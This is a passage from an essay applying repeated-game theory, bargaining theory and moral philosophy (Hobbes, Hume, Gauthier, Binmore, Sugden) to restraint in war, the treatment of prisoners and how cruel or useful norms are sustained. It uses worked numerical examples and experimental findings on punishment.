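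That objection seems right about many individual soldiers, but it doesn't explain why the two sides retaliated when someone broke a truce. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, raises a different difficulty. Snipers and gunners occasionally attacked and the other side retaliated, but the exchange usually stopped there. Under strict tit for tat, one shot should have started a feud. The soldiers may have been following something closer to contrite tit for tat, in which the offender accepts one round of punishment and both sides then stop.

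### Controlling one's own soldiers

The laws of war may also exist because generals and soldiers often want different things. *War is Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen, 2014) argues that governments want these laws mainly to control their own forces. A president has to think about the peace that will follow, while a soldier is trying to survive the next assault. International rules help the president control soldiers because outsiders will report abuses and soldiers may fear prosecution.

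Benvenisti and Cohen accept that reciprocity sometimes matters, but they doubt that it can have much effect. Armies mistake accidents for deliberate violations, and a soldier may not expect to live long enough to benefit from the enemy's restraint. Near the end of a war, the losers can't be expected to obey rules that guarantee their defeat, and the winners have little fear of reprisals.

Their theory can explain why an army might keep the rules when its enemy doesn't. Morrow counts seven cases in which one side seems to have chosen not to respond to serious violations by the other. Five concern the treatment of enemy wounded, including by United Nations forces in Korea and by Israel in 1973. But seven cases are few, and across the whole data set each side's conduct followed its enemy's much more closely than this theory alone would predict.

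Indiscipline doesn't explain the worst cruelty either. Of the 61 cases that IILJ's draft places at the lowest level of compliance, 57 appear to have been government policy. Better control over soldiers would have prevented many smaller crimes, but in those 57 cases the soldiers were mostly doing what their governments wanted.

### Why the law forbids reprisals against prisoners

In the law of war, a reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that one side commits in response to an enemy's violation, to make the enemy stop. Starving prisoners because the enemy is starving yours would be a reprisal, and tit for tat requires it. Yet the Geneva Conventions of 1929 and 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners, and the 1949 conventions require governments to respect the rules in all circumstances, including when their enemies break them.

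The oldest objection to reprisals, which Osiel discusses in *The End of Reciprocity*, is that they punish the innocent. A prisoner denied food in reprisal hasn't starved anybody and can't change his government's policy. In the repeated-game model, he appears only as part of an army's payoff.

Reprisals also face practical objections. Reports from enemy camps are unreliable, and each side may see the other's reprisal as a new crime. Reprisals also give governments an excuse for cruelty they wanted anyway. The officers at Fukuoka acted under a Japanese law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes punishable by death. Their leader later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids by frightening the mothers of American airmen. Some armies and armed groups still defend their violations by pointing to what the enemy has done.

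An army can suffer for mistreating prisoners even if its enemy obeys the ban and doesn't do the same in return. Soldiers who hear that the enemy kills its captives are less willing to surrender, so the enemy has to fight for positions that might otherwise have been given up. Governments may also put enemy officers on trial after the war, and neutral states may withdraw their help. These consequences are a reason to doubt the view, which Osiel attributes to realists about international politics, that restraint can't last unless each side is free to retaliate.

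Governments don't entirely trust the ban, either. During the Second World War, some Nazi prisoners in American camps murdered fellow Germans they considered disloyal. American courts sentenced the killers to death, but the United States didn't execute them until the war was over. Morrow mentions this as an example of how cautiously governments punish prisoners when the enemy holds their own men. Part of the deterrent may survive because each side suspects the other would break the law if provoked.

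George Washington tried to keep the threat of retaliation without carrying it out. During the American Revolutionary War, the British treated captured Americans so badly that more died in captivity than in battle. Washington told the British commander, Lord Howe, that he intended to retaliate. But when his army captured 221 British soldiers at Princeton, he ordered his officers to treat them humanely. The order benefited the prisoners, who had no say in how Howe ran his prisons, but an enemy who learned of it would have had less reason to believe Washington's next threat.

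## Why can reciprocity also keep cruel norms in place?

Stalin used punishment to enforce a norm of fighting on when he declared that soldiers who surrendered were liable to execution. A commander could enforce a norm of killing prisoners in the same way, by punishing any officer who spared one. The reasoning behind g ≤ δh implies that a heavy enough penalty makes it in a person's interest to obey, whatever the rule requires.

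The folk theorem already implied this, since the outcomes it allows include some that are terrible for everyone.

### A hundred prisoners with dials

The researcher Jessica Taylor gives an extreme example. A hundred prisoners sit in separate cages, each with a dial that goes from 30 to 100. The temperature in every cage is the average of the hundred settings, in degrees Celsius. The heat never kills the prisoners, but they would all rather be cooler.

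If the prisoners set their dials only once, they all choose 30, because a lower setting makes each prisoner cooler whatever the others do.

Now suppose they set their dials again every ten seconds and follow a rule. Everyone sets 99. If anyone goes lower, everyone sets 100 in the next round and then returns to 99. Anyone who sets less than 100 in a punishment round brings on another one. A prisoner who thinks of turning the dial down to 30 for one round faces these temperatures:

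| | If the prisoner obeys | If the prisoner sets 30 | Saved now | Extra heat next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Punishment round | 100 | 99.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

Obeying is better if the discounted extra heat is at least as large as the saving. A discount factor of 0.70 is enough in both kinds of round, which makes the rule subgame-perfect. Prisoners with a discount factor of 0.72, the value used earlier for the armies, would stay at 99 degrees forever.

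Repetition has the opposite effect here from the one it had on the armies, which could show restraint only because they met more than once. A single round of this game gives the best possible result, and repeating it makes the misery possible even though no guard or ruler benefits from the heat.

The example doesn't explain how the prisoners came to follow such a rule. It assumes they already expect one another to obey it. A prisoner who saw someone choose 30 might reasonably conclude that the rule was breaking down.

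The rule is also stable only against people who act alone. A lone rebel who stays at 30 forever, while the others keep punishing, lives at 99.3 degrees after the first round, which is worse than obeying. But if two prisoners rebel together, the temperature is 98.6 even when the other 98 punish them forever, so any two who could trust each other would be better off rebelling.

### Punishing those who don't punish

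The prisoners' punishment falls on everyone, including those who obeyed. Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, considers this a serious weakness of reciprocity in large groups. If ten people each cooperate only while all the others do, one defection makes the other nine defect too, and they harm one another as well as the offender. Sripada concludes that moral norms depend on punishment aimed at the offender, and treats this as an alternative to reciprocity, though it is still reciprocity in the broader sense of treating people according to how they have behaved.

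Targeted punishment usually leaves the punisher worse off. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishers benefit the whole group, and people who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. Theorists call these people second-order free riders. If second-order free riders replace the punishers, nobody is left to deter the ordinary free riders.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that a group can sustain a norm by punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, the norm is stable. But they found that this kind of punishment can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not the group benefits.

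Suppose a company has ten officers and a rule that they must kill their prisoners. Obeying costs each officer 3 in lost ransom. If he spares a prisoner, each of the other nine pays 1 to make him lose 2, so he loses 18. An officer who refuses to punish him saves 1, but the remaining eight then punish the refuser too, and he loses 16. So every officer kills his prisoners, and none of them ever has to pay for a punishment.

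Now suppose every other officer also loses 5 for each killing, because the enemy retaliates. All ten would be much better off without the rule. But each officer still compares 3 with 18 when he has a prisoner, and 1 with 16 when a colleague spares one, so they all keep obeying.

Sripada thinks this helps explain why moral norms differ so much between societies. Many of them, such as taboos and rules of hierarchy, restrict people without any obvious benefit to the group. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022) makes a similar point with simulated learners. With the right pattern of sanctions, a group can teach its members to choose any behaviour, whether it leads to prosperity or disaster. But the sanctions in that model are automatic, so nobody can decline to punish.

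If people can refuse to punish violators, a norm's stability depends on how the group treats those who refuse. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, modelled players who interact with their neighbours and pay into a common fund for punishment. Punishment lasted only if the fund also imposed severe enough penalties on people who hadn't paid into it. Henrich and Boyd proposed a gentler solution, a slight tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone obeys, people seldom have to punish and lose little by doing it, so even weak conformity can keep them willing. The same conformity would preserve a cruel norm just as well if most people already followed it.

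Some evidence suggests that people punish those who fail to punish. In an experiment in India and the United Kingdom, bystanders strongly punished people who broke a norm and also punished fellow bystanders who did not punish the offender.

### Punishing the generous

People don't always use punishment to support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. For each token put in, every member received 0.4 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. In one version, players could also pay one token to take three away from another member anonymously.

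In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities players punished high contributors about as harshly as low ones. Average contributions in six of the cities show how much difference this made:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
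|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Herrmann and colleagues found that contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

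"Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) suggests that revenge is the likeliest motive in most cities for antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round generally spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but a high contributor was a sensible guess. A few angry free riders can therefore make it costly to be generous. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where more people excused tax evasion and fare dodging. But because the study tested only one group of students from each city, it is hard to know what caused the differences.

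*Punishment as a Means of Competition* suggests another motive. Once a group accepts punishment, its members can use it against anyone who has more than they do. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, a punisher who gives up one token gains two relative to the victim. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, antisocial punishment evolves in simple evolutionary models only if it brings the punisher some further benefit, which might be status.

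Later work has found the same problem outside universities. In 2011 Gächter and Herrmann studied 566 younger and older people from Russian cities and villages. Contributors faced substantial punishment in all four groups, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation. A meta-analysis covering 18 societies found that punishment promotes cooperation more strongly where people trust one another more.

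### Paying to enforce a harmful rule

Antisocial punishers may be acting on private grudges. An experiment at Monash University in Melbourne tested whether people would also enforce a shared rule that made their group poorer. The 232 students played 20 rounds in groups of four. In the harmful version, each unit contributed returned only 0.2 units to each member, or 0.8 in total, so the group earned the most if nobody contributed.

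Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round, out of a possible 20. With punishment, they contributed 3.4, and each player earned 10.8 units less over the whole game. Players mostly punished low contributors. The computer changed everyone's labels after each round, which made revenge difficult.

The researchers then asked 115 other people how appropriate each possible contribution was, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Those who saw records of groups with more punishment tended to condemn giving nothing more strongly, so the punishment may have helped sustain the norm.

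The norm was fairly weak, since players kept most of what they could have contributed. It also wasn't cruel. Contributing a unit cost the giver 0.8 and gave the other three players 0.6 between them, so these students seem to have applied an ordinary rule of generosity where it did harm. They might have been much less willing to punish someone for refusing to hurt a victim.

### How foot-binding ended

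Real societies have enforced far worse norms. For centuries, many Chinese families bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones broke, which left them in pain and partly disabled for life. A mother who refused might have left her daughter without a good marriage, because other families wanted brides with bound feet. Those families could punish her refusal without giving anything up, simply by choosing another bride.

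The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families might all have preferred to give up foot-binding, but none could safely do so alone. From the 1870s, missionaries and later Chinese reformers founded societies whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave the daughters somewhere to find husbands, so the families could safely give up the practice as a group, like the two prisoners who rebel together.

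Footbinding could end very fast. Sidney Gamble's survey of Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, found that nearly all the women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of the girls born after 1919 did.

Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates (2017) offer a different explanation from Mackie's. They argue that foot-binding kept girls sitting at home spinning and weaving, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work less valuable. Governments also banned the practice. If Bossen and Gates are right, many families stopped binding girls' feet because they no longer gained from it, and the pledges mattered less than Mackie thought.

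### Competition between groups

Harmful norms are probably less common than useful ones, since most societies have norms that help people share food, keep promises and manage water. If punishment can stabilise any norm, it doesn't explain this difference by itself, so defenders of the reciprocity argument also need some process that selects better norms from the stable ones.

Competition between groups may partly determine which norms spread. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that when a group punishes violations, obeying its norms is in each member's interest. Different groups can therefore have different stable norms, and groups with more useful norms may grow faster, win wars or attract imitators.

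In *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, Cofnas (2018) discusses an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that some theorists think demonstrates this. Before every round, players chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members couldn't. Most began in the second group, where contributions collapsed. Nearly all of them eventually moved to the first, where they earned more.

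Cofnas objects that people can rarely choose their society so freely. Anyone in the experiment could punish anyone else, whereas in real life the weak usually can't punish the strong. The players also had no chance to meet and decide together.

Competition would work against the ten officers' rule, because a company that provokes its enemy for no benefit is likely to lose. But competition favours whatever makes a group successful, which may include cruelty to outsiders. A company that profits from robbing and killing villagers could outgrow one that leaves them alone. The review's examples of large-scale cooperation include warfare, where people cooperate to harm another group. Competition can also be very slow to remove cruel norms, as the long history of foot-binding suggests.

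### Choosing norms together

People can discuss their norms and change them deliberately. Cofnas describes experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which groups of eight shared a resource. Two of these groups could talk and choose a system of fines before they started, and both quickly agreed on a plan and a penalty for breaking it. They got about 95 per cent of the possible yield, even after the cost of the fines. The hundred prisoners could escape their heat just as easily if they could talk and trusted one another.

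Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas argues that human morality developed under majority control. From at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, he says, coalitions of the majority controlled human bands and deliberately shaped their norms to promote the common good. This would explain why useful norms are common. Majority control also gives most people some protection against a brutal leader, but it gives less protection to a minority, or to captives from another band, if the majority profits from mistreating them.

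### Salience

When people can't talk, they may settle on whichever option stands out. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed this idea, observed that "no gas" is an easier limit for enemies to agree on than "some gas", because with "some gas" they would also have to work out how much, where and against whom. Clear limits like this can help armies show restraint.

Cruel rules can be just as clear as kind ones. "Spare no prisoners" is as simple as "spare all prisoners", and "spare only those of our own religion" is hardly more complicated. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* notes that if newcomers learn simple norms more easily, norms will tend to become simpler over time, but this doesn't make them kinder. Existing practice also stands out. The hundred prisoners might notice 30 because it is the lowest setting, but after years at 99 they would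 probably expect another round at 99.

### Bargaining and fairness

If the parties instead bargain over which equilibrium to play, they have no reason to accept an outcome that is worse for all of them than an available alternative. A standard theory by the mathematician John Nash predicts that they will choose the outcome with the highest product of gains, where each side's gain is how much more it gets than it would without an agreement.

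For the equal armies, this is mutual restraint. Each would get −3 from permanent mutual cruelty, so restraint gives each a gain of 3, and no other arrangement has a higher product of the two gains.

This theory predicts that the unequal armies will agree on some cruelty, even if both are patient enough to keep up full restraint. Each army gains 2 a month from mistreating its captives, but A can make B lose 8, while B can make A lose only 2.5. Without an agreement, A gets −0.5 a month and B gets −6. Mutual restraint would bring both to 0, so their gains would be 0.5 and 6, with a product of 3. If A mistreats its captives in one month out of four and B never does, A averages 0.5 and B averages −2. Their gains are then 1 and 4, with a product of 4, the highest they can reach.

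A and B would both prefer that B gave A food worth 1 a month and nobody mistreated any captives. Better ways of making such transfers can therefore reduce cruelty, although A still gains from being able to threaten it.

Binmore argues that societies evolved fairness norms because they needed a quick way to agree on one of many possible equilibria. In his theory, people ask what they would accept if they didn't know which position they would occupy. They can choose only among equilibria, since no outside power enforces the result. They also start from what each side would get without an agreement, so A's military advantage is already part of the problem they use fairness to solve.

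Under these conditions, Binmore argues, a fair agreement equalises the two sides' gains, weighted by the society's standard for comparing people. If that standard gives both armies' payoffs equal weight, A would mistreat its captives in 55 per cent of months. A would average 1.1 and B −4.4. Each side would gain 1.6 compared with having no agreement, but B's captured soldiers would suffer more than under Nash's bargain.

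The weights come from a society's history, including who had power in it. Binmore thinks fairness can change the outcome when people apply old weights to a new problem. But if they face the same problem for long enough, the weights adjust until the fair outcome is the one bargaining would have produced anyway, which for these two armies is one month of cruelty in four.

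## Does a self-interested reason to refrain amount to a moral reason?

Suppose an officer can sell half the food meant for his prisoners and is almost certain that nobody will find out. The reasons for restraint discussed so far are that the enemy might retaliate, strangers might hear what he did, or colleagues might punish him. None of these gives him much reason not to sell the food. If he still should not sell it, either he has some less obvious interest in refraining or his reason has nothing to do with his interests.

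### The fool and the knave

Hobbes's fool thinks it reasonable for a person to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. One example in *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition) is an heir who kills the reigning king, even his own father, to take the throne. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such a plot to succeed, and that if it did, others would learn from it to do the same to the new king. This is a good answer for rebellions, because they are risky and public.

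Hobbes's argument works less well against small, secret crimes. His main reply concerns a man who "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and Hobbes treats breaking an agreement as a way of declaring it. But an officer who secretly sells rations makes no such declaration. He does rely on other people's mistakes, which Hobbes says nobody can safely count on, but after a few years in the job he may know quite well how often anyone checks the stores.

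A century later, Hume described a more careful cheat in the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that no society could survive without rules of property. He generally follows the rules and breaks them only when he can profit without noticeably damaging society.

Given the armies' numbers and a discount factor of 0.72, such a man would be cruel to prisoners whenever the chance of discovery was below about 26 per cent, and restrained otherwise. The repeated-game argument gives no grounds for criticising him, because he follows it exactly.

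Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He pointed out that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to some large temptation and lose their reputation for good. That gives even a heartless knave a reason to be careful, but only because he is more likely to be discovered than he thought. Otherwise Hume relied on feelings, arguing that most people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and that a knave who is never caught has still given up a clear conscience for "worthless toys and gewgaws". A man who doesn't mind being treacherous has given up nothing he values, and Hume accepted that such a man has lost "a considerable motive to virtue".

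Hume may have changed his mind about this. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, notes that in the earlier *Treatise* Hume claimed that injustice always harms a person's own long-term interests, because it weakens the general practice of justice. Sugden finds that claim surprising, since Hume understood how people leave the work of draining a shared meadow to their neighbours. In a large society, one officer's theft hardly weakens the general practice.

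### Gauthier's answer to the knave

Gauthier wanted an answer that would persuade even people with no moral feelings. He called someone who always chooses the act with the best results for himself a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by betraying them, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because other people can partly read their characters and are more willing to cooperate with them.

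Suppose two captains hold some of each other's men. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what they did. As before, the payoffs are 0 each for mutual restraint, −3 each for mutual cruelty, and 2 for a captain who is cruel alone, with −5 for the other. A share r of all captains are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and show restraint; otherwise both are cruel. When a constrained captain meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that the constrained captain mistakes the other for a constrained maximiser and is exploited.

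A captain who never cooperates and never exploits anyone gets −3. Successful cooperation is worth 3 more than that, being exploited is worth 2 less, and exploiting someone is worth 5 more. The expected payoffs are therefore

constrained: −3 + 3rp − 2(1 − r)q

straightforward: −3 + 5rq.

The constrained captain does better if 3rp − 2(1 − r)q > 5rq, which rearranges to

p/q > 1 + 2/(3r), or in general p/q > 1 + g/(r(h − g)).

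If half of all captains are constrained, the constrained ones must be about 2.3 times as likely to recognise each other as to be deceived by an impostor.

| Share constrained (r) | Recognise each other (p) | Fall for an impostor (q) | Constrained captain gets | Straightforward captain gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −3.1 | −2.9 |

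The last row shows that good judgment isn't enough if too few people are trustworthy. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constraint is the better choice only if more than about 22 per cent of captains are already constrained. The calculation also treats that share as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may apply only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. If all the captains are choosing what sort of person to be, each has to guess what the others will choose, and a population of straightforward maximisers is stable too.

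The condition doesn't contain a discount factor. In the repeated game, a captain shows restraint because cruelty would leave him worse off from then on. Two constrained captains who meet both hold back, even though each could gain 2 by being cruel and would lose nothing later. Two armies of constrained maximisers who recognised each other would show restraint even in the last month of a war. Others also have to judge what a captain would do before he does it, whereas in the repeated game they have to find out what he has done.

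### Is it rational to go through with it?

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition and, once a person has it, to act on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's first objection to Gauthier is that the constraints this disposition imposes aren't really in a person's interest. Suppose an eccentric offers a woman ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose her, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of her hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" It is rational to press the button. But when her roommate solves a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word, it hardly seems rational to tear out her hair, since she keeps the money either way.

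Gauthier's best reply is that the captains' situation is different, because the benefit depends on what each of them would do. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the driver can see that the man will pay him once they reach town. Carlsmith is happy to pay in such cases, whether or not we call it rational. People who can keep such agreements do better, but this doesn't prove that a man already safe in town would be making a mistake if he walked away. Binmore's objection is relevant here too. If the man could bind himself in the desert, he made his real choice there and ordinary game theory covers it. If he couldn't, he has no self-interested reason to pay now.

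Gauthier also has to explain why people should keep an agreement they never made. According to the philosopher Mintoff, morality on this theory requires whatever people would agree to if they bargained rationally, from a rational starting point and with perfect information. But someone who would agree to tear out her hair for enough money has no reason to do it now for nothing. Gauthier replied that because the bargaining can't actually take place, following the principles it would produce brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That reply may appeal to people who value voluntary associations, but it gives the knave no reason to comply because he doesn't value them.

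A more practical reply is that people who are ready to accept a reasonably fair arrangement can avoid a lot of bargaining and fighting. Two captains who both expect to spare all prisoners don't need a treaty. But this reply supports only the arrangement people actually expect, which may differ considerably from the one ideal bargainers would choose.

### The wrong kind of reason

Carlsmith's second objection is that, even if Gauthier can answer all this, his theory gives the wrong type of reason. Carlsmith imagines an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, a bit like saving too little for retirement. The homeless man's pain matters only because it explains why he would have refused any agreement that allowed the beating. But someone who felt guilty about the beating would be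 thinking of the man's pain, and other people would condemn the egoist in a way they wouldn't condemn someone for saving too little.

The repeated-game argument has the same problem. If the prisoners' own army lost all its captives in an escape, that army might have no way to retaliate. A beating would hurt the prisoners just as much as before, but their captors would no longer have a self-interested reason to refrain.

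Hobbes and Hume both distinguished self-interested reasons from moral ones. Hobbes wrote that an unjust man may do what justice requires out of fear, but remains unjust because his will follows the apparent benefit of the act. A just man has "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found" and scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Hume wrote that someone who calls another man his enemy speaks the language of self-love and expresses feelings that come from his own position, but if he calls the man vicious or depraved, he has to take a point of view that his listeners can share. An officer who opposes starving prisoners because "if we starve their men, they'll starve ours" gives a reason that matters mainly to his own side. If he says that starving prisoners is vicious, he expects the enemy and neutral parties to agree. Hume left self-love out of his account of where morals come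 from because what serves one person's ambition doesn't serve another's.

Carlsmith once thought this objection was decisive but now gives it less weight. Someone who cares about the homeless man already has the right kind of reason, and Gauthier's theory allows them to act on it. Gauthier also wanted to convince people who don't care. If reasons for action depend on what a person wants, as he assumed, an argument that convinces an egoist has to appeal to something the egoist wants. He added that people who benefit from working together, such as the members of an orchestra, tend to become fond of one another, so self-interest may become real concern.

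This reply explains why a self-interested argument against cruelty is useful, but it doesn't make the egoist's reason a moral one. If the egoist spares the man because the beating would harm his own interests too much, he is doing what morality requires, but for a reason that could just as easily have led him to go ahead.

### Threats and power

Carlsmith's third objection is that Gauthier's theory rewards threats and exploitation. In the bargain between the unequal armies, the stronger army, A, got to mistreat its captives in one month out of four because having no agreement would have been much worse for B. Gauthier tried to rule out such bargains with what he called the Lockean proviso. Under this rule, before people bargain, they must not make others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The proviso forbids pushing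 someone into a pond, but it doesn't require rescuing someone who is already drowning. It also prevents either army from using its power to mistreat captives as a bargaining advantage. Both start from 0, and the best they can agree on is full restraint.

But A has no obvious reason to accept the proviso, which would cost it 0.5 a month. Gauthier argued that threateners wouldn't carry out their threats, since doing so would harm them too. That doesn't help B, because A gains 2 from its cruelty whatever B does. (It is also an odd argument from someone who thinks people can commit themselves to costly acts.)

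Carlsmith prefers another of Gauthier's arguments, that rational people might commit in advance to a world without threats because carrying out a threat harms both sides. If B credibly refused anything less than full restraint, A would choose 0 over the −0.5 it gets without an agreement. But if A didn't believe B, the refusal would leave B with −6 instead of −2, while A would lose only 1. A could also commit just as firmly to refusing full restraint. So the proviso needs support from outside the bargaining, such as a belief that extortion is wrong.

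The last of the four objections is that the theory makes a person's moral status depend on power. Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can give himself one happy day or give the other man two. Big can also give himself three happy days by burning Little alive. Cooperation would bring Big only two, so if he is an egoist, Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to spare Little. Skill at lying has a similar effect. A con man whom nobody can see through will find partners even if he is untrustworthy, so he has no reason to become trustworthy.

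The best reply is that other people may care about Little and ensure that Big would lose too much by the burning, just as other captains could protect prisoners whose own company no longer existed. But Little is then safe only if he has powerful enough friends, and Big still has no reason that concerns Little himself. Carlsmith suggests calling what Gauthier describes "cooperation" and keeping "morality" for something else. This seems right, and it lets us keep what is useful in the theory. Gauthier accepted that some beings, including animals, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

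### Feelings that pay because nobody calculates them

A partner who reconsiders his loyalty at every opportunity is less attractive than one who never considers betrayal. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Frank argued that moral feelings benefit people by committing them to acts that go against their interests when the time comes. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses this idea to explain how such feelings evolved, an explanation that doesn't require people to meet more than once.

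In one of their examples, a trust game, the first player has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them to the second player, which doubles them to 6. The second player then decides how much to give back. A selfish second player would give back nothing, so the first player keeps the money and they end up with 3 and 0. But if the second player would feel bad about keeping everything and would return 4, and the first player can see this, they end up with 4 and 2. The second player is 2 euros richer because of the feeling, although returning the money costs 4 at that moment.

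Friendship can work in a similar way. Suppose two friends each have an independent, even chance of being lucky and having 3 or being unlucky and having 0. If only one is lucky, sharing leaves them with 2 each. Friends who share average 1.75, compared with 1.5 for friends who don't. But once a friend knows that she is the lucky one, sharing leaves her with 1 less. A friend who calculates wouldn't share at that point, so it is better to find one who really cares. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this explains why people worry so much about sincerity, and why they help a friend who will probably never be able to return the help, saying "you would have done the same for me".

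Unlike Gauthier's captain, the sincere person doesn't have to act against her own preferences, because when the time comes, she wants to share. She also shares for her friend's sake, which is the right kind of reason.

Like constrained maximisation, the account requires that others can recognise the feeling. Someone who seems to care but doesn't would do best, and if such people became common, nobody would trust the signs of caring. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a never-ending struggle between people who are sincere, people who fake it, and people trying to tell them apart. They cite evidence that people can tell the sincere from the fake to some degree. In one experiment, participants looked at photographs taken before an ultimatum game and guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. In another, a player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and a partner proposed how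 to divide the money. Players invested more often when partners could make promises, and partners kept their promises.

People also respond to what someone else has chosen, not only to the result. They reject an unequal offer less often if a computer generated it. This makes sense if anger evolved to influence other people's choices, since getting angry can't make a computer more generous.

The evidence suggests that commitment helps explain moral feelings, but not that it justifies them. The same process can favour vengefulness and extortion. A mafia boss known for destroying any business that refuses to pay will collect more money, even though he loses something each time he destroys one. If the benefits of commitment to grateful people justified their gratitude, its benefits to him would justify his vengefulness too.

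A knave also cannot become sincere just because he learns that sincerity pays. Hume thought that a man who could remodel his own character would choose benevolence over any other desire, because it is pleasant to feel and because other people wish a generous man well but envy a greedy one's success. He added that people who neglect their duties to society usually would like to be generous but don't feel that way. At most, the knave has a reason to seek company and habits that might change him. If they do, he will no longer be kind out of the self-interest that made him seek them.

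### Do evolutionary models explain morality?

Some philosophers doubt that evolutionary models explain even moral feelings. In a model by Skyrms, pairs of players divide a cake of 10 units. Each demands 3, 5 or 7, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than 10. Players switch to demands that have been earning more, and from most starting points everyone ends up demanding 5, so the model seems to explain fairness.

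Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, reviews and answers the main objections. Justin D'Arms asks what Skyrms has explained, since demanding half is behaviour, and bees help one another without being moral. If players learn to demand half because greedier demands earn less, it isn't clear why anyone would need to feel guilty about asking for more. Philip Kitcher adds that models of this kind leave out moral concepts and people's attitudes towards wrongdoers. J. McKenzie Alexander, who has built many such models himself, thinks that any model of choices and payoffs would fit a world of unfeeling rule-followers equally well, so none can explain why people "really punish".

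Volkov replies with a more specific account of morality. Some philosophers hold that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do, and a model can include both. Volkov places 200 players, some of whom can get angry, on a network where they play prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. In one version, an angry player whose partner defects feels bad (a loss of 1) and may punish the defector. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the defector's by 2, but gives the punisher satisfaction worth 2.

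In this model, players can have the emotion without always acting on it. An angry player may let an offence pass, or even defect himself. In some simulations, cooperators with and without the emotion coexisted, and when the emotion was weaker, some defectors who had it also survived. Whether a player counts as moral depends on his motives, not on whether he cooperates, which fits ordinary life, where people with consciences still do wrong.

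If Alexander's claim is that no model can represent moral motives, this is a reasonable answer. Volkov admits that the model is a very crude picture of anger and leaves out what anger feels like. The model may also assume part of what it should explain, because the satisfaction of punishing seems to count towards the payoffs that determine which type of player spreads. It is purely descriptive, as Volkov says all these models are, so it would equally well fit officers who were furious with a colleague for sparing a prisoner.

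### Expectations and resentment

Perhaps nothing is left to justify once we have explained why people follow moral rules. Binmore and Sugden are both naturalists, who treat morality as part of human behaviour and psychology. For Binmore, moral rules have no authority beyond the fact that people hold one another to them. Sugden explains in more detail why such rules feel like obligations.

Sugden's example is a custom that some British workers had before the welfare state. When one of them was too sick to work, the others took up a collection. Suppose everyone contributes and expects everyone else to, and each person who contributes wants the others to as well. Someone who refuses harms the sick worker by disappointing an expectation that everyone had good reason to hold. The sick worker resents it, and the others sympathise with him because they follow the same rule. Sugden calls their shared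 expectation a normative expectation. Following Hume, he thinks moral obligation consists only of feelings like these.

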